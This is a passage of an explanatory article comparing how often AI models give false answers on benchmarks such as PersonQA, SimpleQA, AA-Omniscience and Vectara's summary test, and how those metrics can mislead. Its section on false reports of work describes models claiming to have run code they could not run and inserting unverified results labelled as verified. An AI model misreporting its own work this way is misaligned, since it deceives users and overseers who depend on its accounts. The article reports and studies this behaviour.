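| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong ("hallucination rate") | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder, presumably no answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |

OpenAI published the first two rows. The other two can be calculated from them if both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. That reading is consistent with each pair adding up to less than 100%.

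OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. The figures are consistent with this. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If those 29 extra answers were to questions that o1 had declined, o3 got about 41% of them right. Questions that a model declines tend to be hard, so o3 could score that badly on them even if it had stored as many facts as o1. But this doesn't explain why o3 declined so rarely, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research.

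o4-mini did worse, with fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to its small size, since smaller models hold less knowledge of the world.

The doubling from o1 to o3 was also specific to PersonQA. On SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, o1 got 44% wrong and o3 got 51% wrong in the same card. Even o1's PersonQA score varied between cards. Two months earlier, OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 had listed o1 at 55% right and 20% wrong. GPT-4.5 itself, a very large model that does not reason at length before answering, got 78% right and 19% wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the company tests recent snapshots of its older models, so their scores may differ from those in earlier cards. Comparing scores within one card is therefore safer than comparing them between cards.

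### How reasoning training can push either way

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can raise the error rate because, like most benchmarks, it gives no credit for declining to answer. Nearly every training problem has an answer, so a model learns to decline less often, and this may carry over to questions about people or court cases. A long chain of reasoning also contains many intermediate claims, and a false one near the start can affect all the later ones.

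Reasoning can lower the error rate too. A model may write out several candidate answers before replying, and developers can train it to decline to answer when they conflict. The model can also check a date against other dates or run a web search.

Song, Shi and Zhao isolated the harmful effect of reinforcement training in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They altered solvable mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for example by removing necessary information. Standard reinforcement training reduced the rate at which models correctly replied that these problems couldn't be solved as stated, by more than 80% in some cases. Making such problems 10% of the training set reversed much of this decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions outside mathematics.

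This is good causal evidence because the team compared models before and after training and then changed the mix of problems. It also suggests the fault comes from what the grader rewards, not from reasoning itself.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. The team tested 20 models and found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model, improved abstention but did not fully fix the problem.

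One of the reasoning models in that comparison was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model, a method called distillation. This differs from the reinforcement learning that produced o3, and the training method seems to affect how often a model confabulates. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao and colleagues compared models trained in different ways. Models that first learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning generally confabulated less on factual questions. Models trained with distillation alone, or with reinforcement learning but no worked examples first, confabulated more.

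Yao and colleagues also read the reasoning and described two faults in it. In "flaw repetition", a model repeats the same mistaken logic on every attempt, so the extra length doesn't serve as a check. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer does not follow from the reasoning. Longer reasoning can't fix the second fault, because the error arises after the reasoning ends.

The first reasoning models had in fact looked more cautious than their predecessors. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024 with these results:

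| SimpleQA, 2024 | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |

The two small models make the clearer comparison. They had almost the same share of right answers, but the reasoning model, o1-mini, gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined far more often. It declined 28.5% of these questions in 2024, while o4-mini declined about 1% of them in 2025. Both are small reasoning models from OpenAI, so there is no simple rule that reasoning makes models confabulate more or less.

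Whether DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 does better than V3, the model it was built on, depends on the task. DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, against 24.9% for V3. But in a test by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, R1 added unsupported claims to 14.3% of its summaries of short documents and V3 to only 3.9%. Many of R1's additions were true statements that the document did not contain. These would be welcome to a reader who wants background, but not to one who needs an accurate summary of a contract.

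GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model that invented far fewer references than GPT-4o mini in Naser's 2026 test, is further evidence against blaming reasoning itself.

### The fall from GPT-5 onwards

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported a large drop in errors. It used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, allowed web search, and counted the responses with at least one major factual error:

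| Model | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| o3 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.8% |

By this measure, o3, which had prompted the alarm, was hardly worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5 made fewer errors when it reasoned than when it did not, although people had feared the opposite because of the PersonQA scores.

Without web search, the improvement on short questions was much smaller. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported 46% wrong answers for o3 and 40% for GPT-5 with reasoning, while the share of right answers rose only from 54% to 55%. Search can't fully explain the bigger drop on ChatGPT prompts, because o3 had search there too. On two tests of longer factual writing, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without search. The improvement was probably larger there because a model writing several paragraphs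 can leave out a doubtful detail, whereas the answer to a SimpleQA question is exactly that detail.

Search greatly improves accuracy on the short questions themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o from memory. No change of model described here improved accuracy by close to 52 points. A person who uses a current chatbot with search may therefore rarely see a false birthday, even though the same model produces many in a test without search.

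OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6, from the summer of 2026, contain two quite different results. In July, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made "slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5". In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model that had been ChatGPT's default. The two comparisons therefore used different baselines and different versions of Sol.

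The August test had three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model, with web access, checked the answers for mistakes. Sol improved by a similar amount on all three sets. The smaller Luna cut errors by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial set but only about 30% on the other two.

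Testing models on conversations that users flagged favors the newer model. If two models are equally unreliable but make different mistakes, the newer one will do better on prompts chosen because the older one failed on them. This bias affects OpenAI's comparison to the extent that the flagged answers came from GPT-5.5. The July card relied entirely on flagged conversations, but the gain in overall factual accuracy was still slight. Sol was, however, significantly less likely to repeat the specific error the user had reported.

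OpenAI also reports two measures, the share of claims that are false and the share of responses with at least one false claim. They can disagree. Imagine one model that makes 10 claims per response, 2% of them false, and another that makes 30, 1% of them false. If errors are independent, the shares of responses with an error are

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% and 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

The second model is twice as reliable per claim, but more of its responses contain a mistake. Reasoning models that write long, detailed answers are likely to look better when errors are measured per claim than per response.

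None of these figures is the error rate in everyday use, as OpenAI says of its hard prompts. In July, OpenAI came closer to measuring that rate with a method it calls deployment simulation. It sampled real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply, and used a model to label the results. Because the sampling did not favour failures, the method can estimate how often a behaviour occurs per 100,000 replies. It predicted 10% less "concealed uncertainty", meaning replies that hide the model's doubts. OpenAI implies that fabricated facts increased in the simulation, but describes their overall rate as very low and the labels for this category as less precise than others. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, so small changes mean little.

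### What AA-Omniscience counts

Comparing models from different companies requires an independent tester. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a benchmark for this in November 2025. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The tested models answer from memory, without tools.

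The benchmark has three main measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and refusals.
- The net score, first called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and a refusal costs nothing.

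On the second measure, a hallucination rate of 70% means that when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time instead of declining to answer. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were false.

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, is a good example. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its accuracy in September as 67.2% and its hallucination rate as 72.6%. It missed 32.8% of the questions, so the share of all questions with a wrong answer was

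0.328 × 0.726 = 23.8%

and the net score was 67.2 − 23.8, or 43.4. Artificial Analysis also reported that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Right and wrong answers together come to 91.0%, so the other 2.4% were presumably partial answers.

Its predecessor, Fable 5, had 65.4% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly and had the same net score, 43.4. The hallucination rate rose by nine points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but false answers rose by fewer than two per hundred questions. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and the additional right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score.

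Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older model, had the lowest hallucination rate when the benchmark appeared, at 28%. It also reported that Haiku, like all but three of the models tested, gave more wrong answers than right ones. If a is Haiku's accuracy, it gave wrong answers to 0.28 × (1 − a) of all questions. Since a must be less than that share, Haiku's accuracy was below 22%, and its wrong answers were between 22% and 28% of all questions.

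| | Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 28% | 73% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22–28% | 24% |
| Right, of all questions | under 22% | 67% |

The two models gave about the same number of false answers, but the newer one gave at least three times as many right ones. Anthropic's models would seem to have become far worse if judged by hallucination rate alone.

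The measure is still useful because it shows how a model behaves when it lacks a fact. This matters to someone who asks about an obscure drug interaction without realising that the model doesn't know the answer. But a useless model can also have a very low rate. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

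### Three measures, three winners

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark, removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score.

Most of the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. Carbon's accuracy a satisfies a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, so it is about 59%. Argon's net score was at most 46, the third-best score, and its hallucination rate was 4%, so its accuracy was at most about 49%.

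| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Argon is almost never wrong, but it fails to give a full, correct answer to at least half of the questions.

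Which model is best depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points. Fable 5.1 then scores 68 − 22k per hundred questions and Carbon scores 59 − 5k, so they tie when k is about 0.5. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if k is smaller, as it might be for someone brainstorming quiz questions, and lower if k is larger. Argon could overtake Carbon only if k were about 4 or more, which corresponds to a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. The standard net score sets k at 1, which is as arbitrary as any other value.

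Artificial Analysis uses another rule in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the total score on accuracy and 5% on one minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would score 5 of those 15 points, while a model with 40% accuracy and a 90% hallucination rate would score 4.5.

The same split between measures appeared in earlier results. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 57%, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, one point ahead of the next model, although three versions of Claude were more accurate. Astra's accuracy must have been at most about 65%, the third-best figure, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions, compared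 with 24% for Fable 5.1.

Gemini changed more than any other model family here. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 and a hallucination rate of 88%, which together imply that it was right on about 54% of the questions and wrong on about 41%. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon, also a reasoning model, was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. The question set and the grading changed in between, but the revision removed easy questions and lowered most models' net scores, so it can hardly have produced a gain this large.

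Most of that improvement came from abstention. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it couldn't get right, while Carbon declined to answer most such questions. The share of right answers rose by only about five percentage points. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers can cut confabulation sharply if they accept unanswered questions. Anthropic's models moved the other way. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate had climbed to 50% because it responded more often when uncertain.

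### Scores that move when the test changes

One aggregator of benchmark results listed Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate at 15.1% in October 2026 and 4.3% in November. The October revision of the benchmark questions may not fully explain the drop.

Removing a question that Argon had answered correctly would not change its hallucination rate, because the formula leaves out correct answers. The revision could lower the rate only if it removed questions that Argon had got wrong. Suppose the new set is half of the old one, and Argon answered half of the questions correctly in both. The old rate of 15.1% then applies to 3,000 of the 6,000 questions, which gives 453 wrong answers. The new rate of 4.3% applies to 1,500 of the 3,000 questions, which gives about 65. The 3,000 removed questions would have to include 388 of the 453 wrong answers, or 86%, although they were supposed to be the easy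 ones.

Easy questions with faulty answer keys could explain some of Argon's drop from 15% to 4%, because a good model would give the true answer and lose the point. But they should have affected other models too, and Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 73% to about 69%. More likely, something about Argon also changed, such as the version Google was serving or the settings Artificial Analysis used for the test. Since either the model or the test could have caused the drop, it is not evidence that Argon became more truthful in a month.

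Changing the grader can have a similar effect. The Decoder gave Fable 5's hallucination rate as 55% at its launch in June 2026, with a net score of 40. By September the rate was 63.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that in August GPT-5.6 Luna had replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the model that marks the answers. The June figures imply that Fable 5 was right on about 61% of the questions and wrong on about 21%. The September figures are 65% and 22%. The share of wrong answers barely changed. The hallucination rate rose mainly because more answers were marked right, and the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly.

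The new grader is a likely cause, since it may have accepted answers that the old one marked as partial, though Artificial Analysis could also have changed how it ran the model. It described the effect on its overall index as small, less than a point for most models. A measure that divides by the number of missed questions is more sensitive to such changes when a model misses few.

Artificial Analysis did test whether models had learned the published questions during training. Leaked answers would have raised scores on the public questions, but across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

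### False reports of work

Tests of short facts miss false statements that models make about their own actions. This kind of confabulation matters more now that reasoning models write code, run programs and search files. In April 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no way to do so. In one conversation the model claimed that a result came from a laptop outside ChatGPT.

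The problem persisted in 2026. While monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had edited a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had just inserted the expected result. OpenAI reports other fabricated research results, and describes the absolute rates of such misbehaviour as low. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In coding work inside OpenAI, however, it took seriously unwanted actions of all kinds more often than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI suspects is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings.

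An invented result in a draft is harder to catch than an invented case in a brief. A lawyer can look up *Varghese* in a minute, but a colleague has to read or rerun the script to find out that nobody did the calculation.

Some tests also check whether models misdescribe their sources. In *Harvey LAB-AA*, a set of 120 legal tasks, a model reads a case file and writes memos and other documents. One language model then lists statements that the file may contradict or fail to support, and a second re-examines each one and drops the objections that are weak. Under rules that Artificial Analysis introduced with version 1.1, a single material falsehood reduces the headline score for the task to zero, however good the rest is. This would catch errors like Bing's false figures for Gap, but not those in *Mata v. Avianca*, because the test does not check citations to case law.

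### Is there one test from 2023 to 2026?

Three older benchmarks come closest to running unchanged from the early chatbots to current reasoning models.

TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions on which Galactica did poorly, dates from 2021, before any of the chatbots discussed here. Its questions and answers have been on the web ever since, so a later model may have learned them in training.

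SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and a simple marking rule, so in principle anyone can test an old model on it. But it appeared only in 2024, and its creators kept questions that OpenAI's models of the time had got wrong at least once in several attempts. This selection makes models of the GPT-4 generation look worse than they would on a neutral sample, just as using flagged conversations does. Google DeepMind later found wrong answers and near-duplicates in the set and released a cleaned version of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and neither are scores with and without web search, even when the questions are identical.

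Vectara's summary test, which began in November 2023, has run the longest. It measures the share of summaries that contain a claim the document does not support, as judged by a model that Vectara built. The first results were 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 and 27.2% for a chat version of Google's PaLM. Vectara then replaced the judge, which cut the measured rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by nearly half, to 1.8% and 1.9%.

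With the newer judge and the same kind of short documents, it is possible to compare a model from the ChatGPT of 2023 with reasoning models from 2025:

| Vectara's test, second judge | Summaries with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 14.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 1.4% |

On this narrow task, the early chatbots were already good, and the best reasoning models were only about as good. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 is five summaries in a thousand, which could easily be chance on a test of about a thousand documents. In November 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, on which GPT-5 and several other reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%. The models of late 2026 were tested in this newer series, which has no results for the chatbots of early 2023 as people used them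 at the time.
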